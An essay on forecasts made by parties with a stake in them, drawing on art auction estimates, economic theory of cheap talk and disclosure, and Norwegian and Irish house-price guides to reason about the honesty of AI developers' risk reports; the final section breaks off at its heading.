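# Honest risk reports from AI developers: evidence from auction estimates and other self-interested forecasts

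## Forecasts made by people with a stake in them

A *self-estimate* is a forecast or risk figure from a party that gains or loses by what it says, and many forecasts fit this description. An auction house estimates what a painting will fetch while competing with a rival for the right to sell it. An estate agent names a likely price for a home in the hope of winning the owner's business. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position when they publish risk reports, which describe a model's dangers and the safeguards around it. Auctions are useful for studying self-estimates because they produce many results quickly. Brady reported in *A spate of auction records can’t conceal a soft market* (2026) that the main New York houses sold about 1,860 lots in one week of November 2026. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI have no comparable record of results.

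Sotheby's estimated Van Gogh's *Blossoming Chestnut Trees*, the most valuable lot of that week, at around $180m, but bidding stopped at $165m on 18 November, according to *Van Gogh painting sells for record $190m at Sotheby’s following Nazi loot claims* (Porterfield, 2026). The painting came from a collection of 12 works that made $358m before fees, against an estimate of roughly $450m. The art adviser Todd Levin told Brady that, to win a big collection, an auction house promises the sellers a minimum total, then divides that total among the individual works. The estimates therefore partly reflect competition with Christie's, as well as what bidders were likely to pay.

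Three months earlier, the AI developer Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026), which grades dangers in words such as "unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely". One of these dangers is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and repeated this explanation in the *System Card* (2026) for its next models. Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November, the day after the Van Gogh sale.

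An auction house estimating a painting's price and an AI developer reporting a model's risk are in much the same position. Each knows more than its readers, because the auction house knows its clients and the developer can test models that nobody outside has used. Each also gains or loses money depending on how readers respond. A forecaster's *stake* is what it gains or loses from the reported figure itself, whatever happens later. An auction house that wins the right to sell a painting by giving a high estimate keeps the business even if the bids are low. A developer that reassures a customer with a low risk figure makes the sale long before anyone learns whether the figure was right.

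### Shading, honest error and sincere bias

Forecasters are *shading* when their stake leads them to report a figure different from the one they believe. A specialist who expects $165m but publishes $180m to please the owner is shading. The Van Gogh result doesn't show that anyone at Sotheby's did this, because a single miss is weak evidence. Prices are hard to predict, and even an honest forecaster will sometimes be far off. On the same day, Christie's sold a tiny Monet for nearly $7m against an estimate of $300,000 to $500,000, according to Artdaily's *Christie's New York Marquee Week Live sales total $967.2 million* (2026).

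Over many forecasts, honest error should fall on both sides of the truth. If the misses lean towards the forecaster's interest, they need another explanation, which may be shading or *sincere bias*. In sincere bias, the forecaster's interest has distorted the forecast, but the forecaster still believes it. A table of estimates and outcomes cannot separate the two, because it does not record what the forecaster believed.

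Economists call a rule *incentive-compatible* if it makes reporting one's true belief the reporter's best choice. Such a rule should stop deliberate shading, but it won't correct a sincere bias, because the forecaster will truthfully report a biased belief.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to measure what people believed as well as what they reported. They put 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company, E-Settle. The buyer and seller published valuations, and the agents publicly advised them. Each agent also gave the experimenter a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14m, and an agent whose private figure came within $3m of theirs earned an extra $3.

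Agents who were shading their valuations only in public could now have given their real estimates and collected the bonus. Instead, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6m on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8m. The researchers also varied the agents' pay: some received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for further business from the client. This made no detectable difference to the private valuations, although with about nine agents in each cell of the design, only a large difference would have shown. Even agents on the flat fee, whose pay did not depend on the price, were biased.

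The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89m, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13m. A further experiment, again with 112 people, paid every agent a flat fee. Private valuations still averaged $16.5m among sellers' agents and $11.3m among buyers' agents. 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5m of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were.

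Professionals showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five sets of doubtful accounts. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for auditors who read that they were working for an outside investor.

These results are not conclusive. The accuracy bonus was a few dollars, nobody risked punishment for fraud, and agents who had already taken a side in public may have wanted to stay consistent. A large reward for accuracy might do better. Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties would, because people cannot correct for a bias they underestimate, and because a lawsuit is remote and unlikely, whereas the client is in the room.

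### What a reader can do

Readers can correct for a bias they know about. Suppose a buyer knows that an estate agent's figures always run 10% high. If the agent believes a house will fetch $500,000 and says $550,000, the buyer can work out the agent's real estimate. But if an honest newcomer says $500,000, the same buyer will think the newcomer means about $455,000, so even people who would rather tell the truth have a reason to inflate.

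Readers can discount forecasts this way only if they know the size of the bias. If some agents exaggerate by 2% and others by 20%, a standard discount is unfair to the careful ones and lets the worst mislead their readers. Readers can also go wrong by comparing a price that includes fees with an estimate that doesn't. The Van Gogh's *hammer price*, the winning bid before fees, was $15m below its $180m estimate, which also excluded fees. The buyer paid $190.4m with fees, so a reader who compares that figure with the estimate would wrongly conclude that the painting comfortably beat it.

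A reader can sometimes learn from what a forecaster leaves out. If the forecaster could easily have proved something favourable and did not, the reader may take the silence as bad news. How well this works depends mostly on whether the reader can check the forecaster's statements. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of communication assume either that speakers can say what they like or that they can withhold facts but not lie about them.

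### When nobody can check the statement

Economists call statements *cheap talk* when the speaker can make them without expense or commitment. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side would do better by changing its behaviour alone. In every equilibrium of their model, the speaker reveals at most which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, the listener does better in the best equilibrium when the two sides' interests are closer.

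*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), illustrates the reasoning with an example. The true value is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants to act on the true value, and the forecaster wants the reader to act on the true value plus some amount b. The forecaster cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if the reader believed it, the forecaster would add b. A reader who expected this would subtract b, the forecaster would then add a little more, and so on without end.

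A biased forecaster can still give believable forecasts by using rough grades. Suppose the forecaster wants the reader to act on a value 0.1 above the true one (b = 0.1) and can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The reader acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A forecaster who sees 0.3 wants the reader to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either grade serves equally well. Anyone who sees a lower value does better with the low grade, and anyone who sees a higher value does better with the high one, which makes both grades believable. In general, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 1/4, and for any b that large or larger, the forecast carries no information.

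A smaller bias of b = 0.02 allows up to five grades, with widths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The grades get vaguer in the direction the forecaster wants to push the reader. For an AI developer that wants its models to seem safer than they are, the vaguest grade would be the most reassuring one. The verbal grades in Anthropic's report resemble these, but that is weak evidence of motive, because a developer with no stake might also choose words like "low" if it did not know enough to give a number.

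All this assumes the listener knows b and the two sides want roughly the same thing. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing if their interests are directly opposed, or if the speaker wants the answer "yes" regardless of the facts. Even when their interests overlap, there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker's message is unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores it.

Comparisons are a partial exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and has no reason to favour either good, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better. The statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a developer might be believable about which of two dangers is greater, even if its assurance that its models are safe deserves little weight. This holds only if the developer is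 indifferent between the two answers, and even a slight private preference could make the comparison unbelievable.

### When silence is bad news

The reader is much better off when the forecaster can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of zero to 100 apples. Suppose the seller says there are at least six. If there were seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes there are exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does best to state the full number. In this process, which economists call *unravelling*, the sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first, which makes silence look worse for those with the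 next fullest, and so on down. Grossman shows that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

The argument holds only if disclosure is practically free, buyers can check the claim afterwards, and a law or a warranty deters lies. Buyers must also know that the seller knows the number, and be willing to assume the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom points out that this depends on a strong assumption, which is that buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Full disclosure can also fail if buyers can take in only some of the data, because there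 is then an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows them the most favourable pieces. Buyers infer that the rest is no better than the worst item they saw, so they are not exactly deceived, but they never find out how bad it is.

AI risk reports meet these conditions only in part. Anthropic's August report contained unflattering facts. The Next Web highlighted one of them, that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for about eleven months on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, which covered some 133 million exchanges. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company for publishing so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside readers have no obvious way to check that presumption. Unlike Grossman's apple seller, the developer may not know the facts either. A company that has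 not run a test has no result to hide, so readers cannot treat its silence as an admission. This gives a developer that fears the result a reason not to run the test.

### Three levers

Anyone who wants more honest self-estimates can reduce the forecaster's stake, increase the penalty for misreporting, or change who reports. The designs that regulators, economists and companies have developed all use at least one of these methods.

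Making less depend on the figure reduces a forecaster's stake in it, for example by paying an appraiser the same fee whatever the valuation. In the cheap-talk example, cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the number of believable grades from two to five. However, the E-Settle experiments suggest that loyalty to a client can bias an agent's judgment even when the agent is paid a flat fee.

If the penalty for misreporting grows with the size of the lie, at some point further exaggeration stops being worthwhile. Fines and lost reputation can both act as this kind of penalty. A warranty can help even where quality is too expensive to verify. In an example from Grossman, a buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a good car much less than the maker of a bad one. Such penalties work best against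 people who know their figure is wrong, because people with a sincere bias don't expect to incur them.

The remaining option is to get the figure from somebody else, or from several people. Wolitzky shows in the slides that two informed speakers can keep each other truthful if the listener can respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike, but concedes that this may not be realistic. A single outsider with no stake would be simpler, if one can be found. The auditors in the study by Moore and colleagues were outsiders, but they judged the accounts more leniently when they believed that the company had hired them.

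## How art auction houses shade their presale estimates

For most lots, an auction house publishes a *presale estimate*, a price range in which its experts think the lot might sell. Economists can compare many thousands of these estimates with the auction results. They largely agree that the experts predict prices well, but disagree about whether the estimates run too high or too low, mostly because they treat unsold lots differently.

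### How a sale works

Owners of the most expensive art have few auction houses to choose from. Christie's and Sotheby's together sell more than 80% of the art that fetches over $1m at auction, according to *Art Auctions* (Graddy and Ashenfelter, 2019). The two houses have often competed hard for sellers. Before 1995, they sometimes charged sellers no commission, gave money to sellers' favourite charities and offered financial guarantees, according to *Auctions and the Price of Art* (Ashenfelter and Graddy, 2002).

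The house's experts base the estimate on what similar works have sold for recently. The owner and the house also agree on a secret *reserve price*, the lowest price the owner will accept. Christie's says in its catalogues that the reserve does not exceed the low estimate (Bauwens and Ginsburgh, *Art experts and auctions*, 2000). Ashenfelter and Graddy put the usual reserve at 70% to 80% of the low estimate. A painting with an estimate of $100,000 to $150,000 would therefore have a reserve of about $70,000 to $80,000.

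At the auction, bidding starts low and rises. Until it reaches the reserve, the auctioneer may keep it moving with invented bids, which people in the trade say come "from the chandelier". If the highest bid meets the reserve, the lot sells at the hammer price. If bidding stops below the reserve, the lot goes unsold. This is called a *buy-in*, although the house rarely buys the lot. In normal times, about a third of Impressionist paintings go unsold.

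An auction house earns most of its money from lots that sell. In an example from Graddy and Ashenfelter, the buyer pays a 25% premium and the seller pays a 5% commission, so the house earns $30 on a hammer price of $100. If a lot doesn't sell, the house gets neither payment, although it usually charges the owner a fee.

### Reasons to aim high or low

An auction house can win an owner's business by giving a high estimate. A high estimate might also raise the bidding if some buyers treat it as a guide to the work's value. *Biased Auctioneers* (Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues, 2023) compares these advantages with those of a low estimate, which may attract more bidders and persuade the owner to accept a lower reserve price.

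Because the reserve depends on the low estimate, the estimate can determine whether the house gets paid. Suppose bidding on a painting will stop at $70,000 and the owner sets the reserve at 75% of the low estimate. If the low estimate is $100,000, the reserve is $75,000 and the painting does not sell. If the low estimate is $80,000, the reserve is $60,000, the painting sells for $70,000, and the house collects $21,000 at the rates above. The owner may be less pleased, because the painting might have sold for more later. A house therefore has reason to give a high estimate while competing for a painting and a lower one once the owner has signed. Estate agents have much the same incentive when they set price guides for home auctions.

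*Are Art Auction Estimates Biased?* (Ekelund, Jackson and Tollison, 2013) concluded that estimates for one group of American painters were too low, and offered further reasons for this. An owner who receives more than the estimate is pleased and may bring the house more business. More people will bid for a cheap painting than for an expensive one, and once bidding starts, competition may push the price higher than it would have gone with fewer bidders.

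Overestimating may also harm the owner later. Graddy and Ashenfelter cite evidence that paintings which failed to sell at auction between two sales returned about 30% less than other paintings. People in the trade call such works "burned". But the failure may not have caused the lower returns, because an artist going out of fashion will have both more unsold works and lower prices. Graddy and Ashenfelter also raise the possibility that auction houses invented the idea of burning to get sellers to accept lower reserves.

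Owners can push estimates up too. If an owner insists on a high reserve, the house may have to raise its low estimate, because the reserve is not allowed to exceed it. Ashenfelter, Graddy and a third economist, Stevens, found support for this in a study of Impressionist and contemporary art. Lots with a narrow gap between the low and high estimates were more likely to go unsold, as they would be if owners had forced the low estimate up.

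The width of an estimate range mostly follows convention. In the data of Aubry and colleagues, Christie's offered 177 lots in the United States with a low estimate of $100,000, and 175 of them had a high estimate of $150,000. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the width of a range about how confident the experts were in their estimate for a particular painting.

### Why honesty ought to pay

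Economic theory still gives a reason to expect honest estimates. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) studied auctions in which, if one bidder has good reason to value an object highly, others probably do too. They argue that this describes paintings better than the older assumption that each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to them. A buyer may want to resell the painting at an unknown price, enjoy owning something that others admire, or be unsure who painted it.

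In this setting, a seller who makes a policy of publishing expert appraisals gets a higher price on average. Poorly informed bidders are cautious because winning would mean that everyone else thought the object was worth less. Good public information makes them less cautious, so they bid more.

Suppose, for example, that two bidders have each researched a painting, and that it is worth the average of their findings, which are 80 and 60. Neither knows the other's finding. The bidder who found 60 should stay in until the price reaches 60. If the rival dropped out at that point, the rival must also have found 60, and the painting would be worth no more than the price. The painting sells for 60 because the losing bidder does not know that the winner found 80. If the house publishes both findings before the sale, both bidders know that the painting is worth 70 and bid it up to that price.

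*On Seller Estimates and Buyer Returns* (Gershkov and Toxvaerd, 2006) uses a general version of this model and stresses that the result requires the auctioneer to commit to a policy in advance. A house that published only good news would gain nothing in the long run, because bidders would come to distrust its silences, like Grossman's apple buyers. Reserve prices complicate this, since good news attracts bidders and bad news keeps them away. But Bauwens and Ginsburgh explain in their summary of the theory that honesty is still the best policy if the seller adjusts the reserve accordingly.

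Unlike the auction house in the model, real houses cannot easily commit to honesty, because outsiders cannot see what their experts believed. A reputation for accuracy may serve as a substitute, but when an estimate misses, it is hard to tell whether the house exaggerated or was honest and unlucky.

The model also assumes that the seller already has something to sell, whereas Christie's and Sotheby's must compete with each other for items. Aubry and colleagues therefore limit the honesty result to an auctioneer with a monopoly. They add that economists have no good theory of which estimate is best when houses compete for paintings and both owners and bidders respond to the figure. This gap is probably the most damaging, because a house that loses a painting to its rival gains nothing from being honest with bidders.

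The model also treats the auctioneer and the owner as one party. In practice, the owner wants a high price and the house wants a sale, and these aims conflict whenever the best bid is close to the reserve. Finally, the model assumes that bidders draw the right conclusions from whatever the house publishes. If some real bidders take estimates at face value, the house can gain by exaggerating them.

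### Counting the lots that did not sell

An early test suggested that the estimates were honest. Orley Ashenfelter reported in 1989 that the midpoint of the estimate was very closely correlated with the price for Impressionist art sold from 1980 to 1982. Abowd and Ashenfelter found that the auction houses' experts predicted prices far better than a statistical formula based on the features of each painting. Ashenfelter and Graddy summarise both studies and conclude that auction houses are generally truthful.

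These findings are good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty. If a house added 20% to every honest estimate, the correlation between estimates and prices would not change. To detect shading, one has to check whether prices are above or below the estimates on average, and the answer depends on which lots one counts.

Suppose a house offers ten lots and estimates each at 100. Seven sell for 110. Bidding on the other three stops at 70, below the reserve, and they go unsold. The highest bids on all ten lots average 98, so the estimates were 2 too high on average. But someone who looks only at the sold lots will conclude that the estimates were 10 too low. The reserve removes the lowest results from the sales record, so the house looks cautious even though its estimates were slightly optimistic.

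Researchers rarely know where the bidding on an unsold lot stopped, and even if they do, the auctioneer might have made up the last bid. They therefore have to assume a price for each unsold lot. If they assume that the three unsold lots in the example would have fetched 60 instead of 70, the average falls to 95.

Bauwens and Ginsburgh studied 1,621 silver teapots and coffeepots that Christie's and Sotheby's sold in London between 1976 and 1990. Of these, 46% fetched more than the high estimate and only 13% fetched less than the low one. These figures may overstate how much the houses underestimated prices, because the sample contained no unsold lots. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each lot's likely reserve from features such as weight, style and maker, and accounted for prices being recorded only when they met the reserve.

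Correcting for the missing lots removed roughly two-thirds of the apparent bias. Before the correction, a piece estimated at £1,000 was expected to sell for about £1,190 at Christie's and £1,210 at Sotheby's. After it, the figures were about £1,065 and £1,070. The remaining bias was statistically significant but small. Christie's estimates were a little low throughout, while Sotheby's were too high for pieces worth less than about £510 and too low for more expensive ones.

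Even this remaining bias is uncertain. Bauwens and Ginsburgh took the midpoint of each range as the experts' prediction. When they instead estimated from the data which point to use, the bias at Christie's was no longer statistically significant. Their correction also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which they could not test because their data lacked the unsold lots.

In more recent data, which include unsold lots, the direction of the bias seems to depend on whether one uses the mean or the median. Aubry and colleagues collected records of about 1.2 million paintings offered at auction between 2008 and 2015, of which 35% did not sell. Among the paintings that sold, the hammer price averaged 14% above the midpoint of the estimate, but the median painting sold for 12% below it. A few lots that sell for many times their estimates, like the tiny Monet at Christie's in November 2026,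 raise the mean without affecting the median.

If each unsold painting would have fetched 60% of its midpoint estimate, which is close to what Aubry and colleagues assume for most lots, the average price for all the paintings, sold and unsold, is about 95% of the estimate. As in the ten-lot example, the estimates then look slightly too high, although they look too low when one counts only sales.

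In 2012, McAndrew, Smith and Thompson tested the effect of leaving out unsold lots. According to Ekelund and colleagues, the study covered 4,174 French Impressionist paintings offered between 1985 and 2001. The researchers used the distribution of prices for sold paintings to estimate what the unsold ones would probably have fetched. With these prices included, they found no bias. When they analyzed only the sold paintings, as most earlier researchers had, they found convincing evidence of bias. Much of the apparent bias in earlier studies may therefore have come from leaving out the unsold lots.

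Ekelund and colleagues used another method and reached a different conclusion. They studied 557 works by "The Eight", a group of early twentieth-century American painters, that auction houses offered between 1987 and 2008. Of these, 135 did not sell. The researchers estimated each work's chance of selling, then used this to adjust their comparison of prices and estimates for the 422 that sold. They concluded that even after this adjustment the estimates were too low, and more so for the more expensive works.

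There are reasons to doubt the size of this bias, and perhaps its direction. The researchers report that estimates understated prices by 20%, but the constant in their printed equation implies about 26%. With the effect they found for more expensive works included, the equation gives a price of about $18,600 for a painting with a $10,000 estimate, before the adjustment for unsold works. The adjustment lowers this figure for works that sold. Taken literally, this means the unsold works would have sold for more, relative to their estimates, than the works that did sell, which is hard to believe of paintings that failed to reach a reserve below the low estimate. The model predicting which works would sell was also weak, significant only at the 10% level. The Impressionist study had over seven times as many paintings and probably deserves more weight.

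### Expensive paintings and disappointed buyers

*Vested Interest and Biased Price Estimates* (Mei and Moses, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that estimates are too high. Mei and Moses found that estimates for expensive paintings were consistently too high over 30 years, and that errors for individual paintings tended to persist. Buyers who bought when the estimate was high later earned unusually poor returns. Mei and Moses took this to mean that auction houses' interests affect their estimates and that some buyers are "credulous".

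An upward bias for expensive paintings would fit how houses compete for them, including the promised totals that Todd Levin described. Ekelund and colleagues suggest that houses also set high estimates to help persuade buyers that they are bidding on a masterpiece. If houses overestimate masterpieces and underestimate ordinary works, studies of different parts of the market could get different results and all be right.

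The evidence for such a split is mixed, however. Bauwens and Ginsburgh found that both houses underestimated the more expensive silver, though a £600 teapot could count as expensive in their study. Aubry and colleagues analysed roughly 57,000 paintings from 2015 and found that the more expensive ones did slightly better against their estimates than the cheaper ones, but the difference was too small to matter. Few of those paintings were masterpieces, so this does not rule out a bias at the very top of the market. Gershkov and Toxvaerd also describe the bias that Mei and Moses found as quite small.

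Before 1973, buyers at Christie's and Sotheby's relied largely on their own research. After that, both houses published estimates for everything they sold. To test whether estimates mislead buyers, Mei and Moses compared paintings that had sold three times, some once before the change and twice after it, and others twice before and once after.

Mei and Moses found that owners who bought before 1973 and sold afterwards did better than owners who both bought and sold after 1973. We would expect this if estimates push prices up, because estimates would have raised only the selling price for the first group but both the purchase and selling prices for the second.

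Gershkov and Toxvaerd showed that honest estimates would produce the same pattern. In the two-bidder example, publishing accurate information raised the price of the painting from 60 to 70. Someone who bought at 60 under the old system and sold at 70 under the new one would make a profit of 10. A later buyer who paid 70 and resold at 70 would make no profit, but nobody would have been fooled. To conclude that buyers are credulous, a researcher would have to show that prices rise by more than honest information can explain.

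Aubry and colleagues raise a different objection to the finding on later returns. When an artist is in fashion, an honest expert will give a high estimate because they expect a high price, and buyers will pay that price because they want the work. When the fashion passes, the price falls. The high estimate came before the poor return but did not cause it. Mei and Moses could not rule this out because they did not account for how the market valued the features of each work.

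Aubry and colleagues took 246 works that sold in 2015 and again between 2016 and 2018, and compared each work's 2015 estimate with a valuation based on its features. Works with high estimates relative to this valuation later earned lower returns, as one would expect if some bidders had relied on the estimates. But the result was significant only at the 10% level, and works that return to auction within three years may not be typical.

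### Checking the experts with a machine

Aubry and colleagues produced the valuations in that test with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They trained it on nearly a million lots from 2008 to 2014, giving it a picture of each painting and details such as the artist, size, materials, auction house and date, but not the presale estimate. They then used it to predict prices for about 57,000 lots from 2015, leaving out the artists whose work sold for the least and the minor auction houses.

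The network predicted prices less accurately than the experts did. It explained 74% of the variation in prices, compared with 68% for a conventional statistical formula and more than 90% for the presale estimates. But the experts could examine a painting's condition and knew who had owned it, and their estimates may have influenced the bidding. The researchers also assumed that every unsold lot was worth 75% of its low estimate, so many of the "prices" in the comparison were calculated from the experts' own figures.

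Even so, the network's valuations contained information that the estimates had missed. About 25% of lots went unsold when the network's valuation was high compared with the estimate, and more than 45% did when it was low. This result does not depend on any assumption about what unsold lots were worth, because whether a lot sold is recorded. An owner who had seen the network's valuation before the sale could have known that the estimate, and the reserve based on it, was probably too high.

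An outside check can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the person it checks. The network had far less information about each painting than the experts did, but its estimates were not influenced by a wish to please the owner, and its mistakes were different from theirs.

Aubry and colleagues then trained a similar network to predict the experts' errors instead of the prices. This can work only if experts repeat their mistakes, and to some extent they did. Artists whose work had done worst against its estimates from 2008 to 2014 did badly again in 2015. Their lots fetched about 21% less than the midpoint estimate on average, with unsold lots counted at the assumed price. For the artists who had done best, the average error was close to zero. Auction houses with relatively low estimates in the earlier years also still had them in 2015.

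However, the network explained only 6.7% of the variation in the errors, so most of it came from things the network could not predict, such as two collectors happening to want the same picture. A reader who knew the record of every house and artist could correct the estimates a little, but would still be wrong about most individual lots.

### Strategy or sincere error

Persistent errors show that the estimates could be better, but not why the experts get them wrong. Experts may be shading their estimates, may be sincerely biased, or may not have learned from past sales. Aubry and colleagues think several causes are at work. Their network could still explain 5.3% of the variation in errors when it was not given the estimate. Without the auction house, place and month of sale, this fell to 3.4%. They take the importance of the auction house as a sign that houses follow different strategies,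 although experts at the same house could also share a sincere optimism.

Removing the artist's identity as well cut the figure to 1.7%. Errors about particular artists persisted across all the auction houses, which is harder to explain as any one house's strategy and looks more like people across the profession being slow to change their minds. The researchers found that estimates tended to be too high for artists whose work had recently lost money for its owners, and too low for artists whose prices had been rising. But this pattern could also be strategic, because a house may not want to advertise a falling market to its collectors.

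Old prices can also act as anchors, pulling later judgments towards them even when they are no longer relevant. If a painting last sold at the height of a boom, an expert may estimate it too high years later. Bidders may anchor on the same old price, and the painting may then sell for what the expert predicted. Comparing the estimate with the hammer price would show no error, even though the boom had distorted both. Auction prices have a general weakness as a test of honesty, because the bidders who set them have usually read the estimate.

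Some mistakes in estimates are hard to explain as strategy. Bauwens and Ginsburgh found that silver experts did not fully use the facts printed in their own catalogues. Heavier pieces, for example, tended to sell for more relative to their estimates, and it is not obvious what a house would gain by ignoring weight. Ashenfelter and Graddy describe a similar finding for paintings. Experts underestimated how much buyers would pay for large ones, and many people in the trade are surprised to learn how strongly size affects price. Ashenfelter and Graddy suggest that biases that change from one sample or period to another are more likely to be honest errors, because a deliberate policy should be steadier.

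In 1995 Christie's and Sotheby's secretly agreed to fix the commissions they charged sellers, and a court later convicted Alfred Taubman, the chairman of Sotheby's, for his part in it. Diana Brooks, the company's former president, testified at the trial that Taubman had also wanted the two houses to give clients similar estimates. She said this was impossible because she could not simply tell the experts to do a dishonest job.

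If that is true, it suggests that experts did not take orders to falsify their figures, even from executives who were willing to break the law over commissions. The experts could still have been sincerely biased. To detect that, researchers would need the experts' private forecasts, made before the sale and with a reward for accuracy, like those in the E-Settle experiment.

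## Price guides in house auctions and the laws against underquoting

Before auctioning a house, an estate agent usually advertises a *price guide*, a figure or range showing roughly what price buyers should expect. At Christie's the reserve cannot exceed the low estimate, but a house's price guide may not be tied to its reserve in this way. *Auction Competitive Dynamics and Guide (List) Prices in a Bubble Market* (Ryan and Brannigan, 2022) cites a study of confidential records from Irish agents, whose guides were typically below the reserve, so a bid at the guide price would usually have been too low to buy the house.

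*Underquoting* means advertising a property below the price that the agent or seller expects or will accept. Economists have better evidence of deliberately skewed estimates in house auctions than in the art market, partly because some agents have admitted to underquoting. They can also study attempts to stop it.

### What the buyer, the seller and the agent want

Buyers want a guide close to the final price, because preparing to bid on a house costs money. In Dublin, the winning bidder pays a non-refundable 10% deposit straight after the auction, so a careful buyer pays for a survey and a title search before bidding. Someone with €500,000 to spend wastes those fees if a house with a €450,000 guide was always going to fetch €600,000.

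Sellers want the highest price they can get. They may agree to a low guide if they think it will draw a crowd that bids the price up.

Agents want a good price too, but they gain less by waiting for one. Norwegian agents typically earn about 2% of the sale price, according to *Pricing and incentives in the housing market* (Anundsen, Nenov and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, an extra $10,000 for the seller is worth only $200 to the agent, who may prefer to close the sale and move on to the next one. In the paper's model, the seller and agent bargain over the asking price, and the agent wants a lower figure because it makes a sale more likely. Inexperienced sellers, who tend to defer to the agent, end up with lower asking prices.

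### Asking below a valuation that everyone can see

Norway was an unusually good place to test whether low figures work. Until 2016, sellers in much of the country hired an appraiser to inspect the home and estimate its value, and buyers saw this valuation as well as the asking price. The valuations were accurate, with a median difference of zero from the sale price. Agents also seem to have had little influence over them, since differences between agents explained less than 2% of the variation in valuations that remained after accounting for the home's features.

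Norwegian homes sell by ascending auction, and bidders submit their bids electronically. Anundsen and colleagues obtained every bid in sales by DNB Eiendom, a large agency, from 2007 to 2015. In 46% of the roughly 74,000 auctions with a valuation, the seller set an asking price below the valuation, by 3.5% on average.

A home with a low asking price may be a worse home, so the researchers focused on 2,577 homes that sold at least twice and compared each home's sales. They also controlled for the valuation, the month and the agent. An asking price 10% below the valuation attracted about one extra viewer and 0.38 extra bidders. A typical auction had seven viewers and slightly more than two bidders. But for every 1% cut in the asking price, the sale price fell by about 0.8%.

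A 10% reduction in the asking price brought in about 0.9 more bidders who stopped below the valuation, and lost about 0.5 who would have reached it. Part of this may be the same effect measured twice, because if a low asking price acts as an anchor and makes everyone bid less, fewer people will reach the valuation. In later data, from 2019 to 2021, asking 10% less sped up the sale by less than half a day.

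Hammervold, Olaussen and colleagues (2025), in *Some like it hot*, reached a similar conclusion from 15,288 Norwegian sales between 2013 and 2019. They combined the number of bids, the number of bidders and the timing of bids into a measure of "auction temperature", then estimated how underpricing affected the temperature and the sale price. Underpricing made auctions hotter, and hotter auctions influenced prices, but underpricing still lowered the sale price overall. The two studies are not fully independent, since they cover the same country in overlapping years and share an author, Dag Einar Sommervoll.

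The main reason for doubt is that a seller may know about a defect the appraiser missed. That seller would ask for less and also receive less, even if the asking price had no effect on bidders. Anundsen and colleagues found no sign that homes with low asking prices needed more renovation around the time of sale, and little evidence that their sellers were in more of a hurry. These checks help, but nobody set the asking prices at random, so the true effect could be smaller than 0.8%.

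### How an agent gains when the seller loses

Norwegian agents often advertise their skill by how far their sales exceed the asking price. Suppose a home valued at $400,000 would sell for that amount if the seller asked for it. If the seller asks for $380,000 instead, the Norwegian estimate implies a sale price of about $384,000. The seller loses about $16,000 and the agent loses about $320 in commission, but the agent can tell the next client that the home sold for 1% over the asking price.

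A comparison with the independent valuation would show that this agent had done badly, but owners cannot easily make one because they would have to collect the valuations from all the agent's old advertisements. An agent who helps choose the asking price can therefore improve the published record by asking for less.

There is some evidence that agents earn more by using low asking prices. *Price-setting and incentives in the housing market* (Anundsen, Røed Larsen and Sommervoll, 2019), an earlier version of the research, ranked agents by how their sale prices compared with the valuations. Low-ranked agents used low asking prices more often than high-ranked ones. Among the low-ranked agents, those who used them more in one year tended to earn more the next, but there was no such link among the high-ranked agents.

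The ranking is partly circular, because a low asking price reduces the sale price and therefore the agent's rank. The link with later earnings is also only a correlation, but it fits the pattern among sellers, who have the most to lose. About half of sellers in their twenties asked for less than the valuation, compared with under 40% of those over 60. Sellers who had tried a low asking price and sold for less than the valuation were also less likely to try it again.

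### Guides in the Dublin boom

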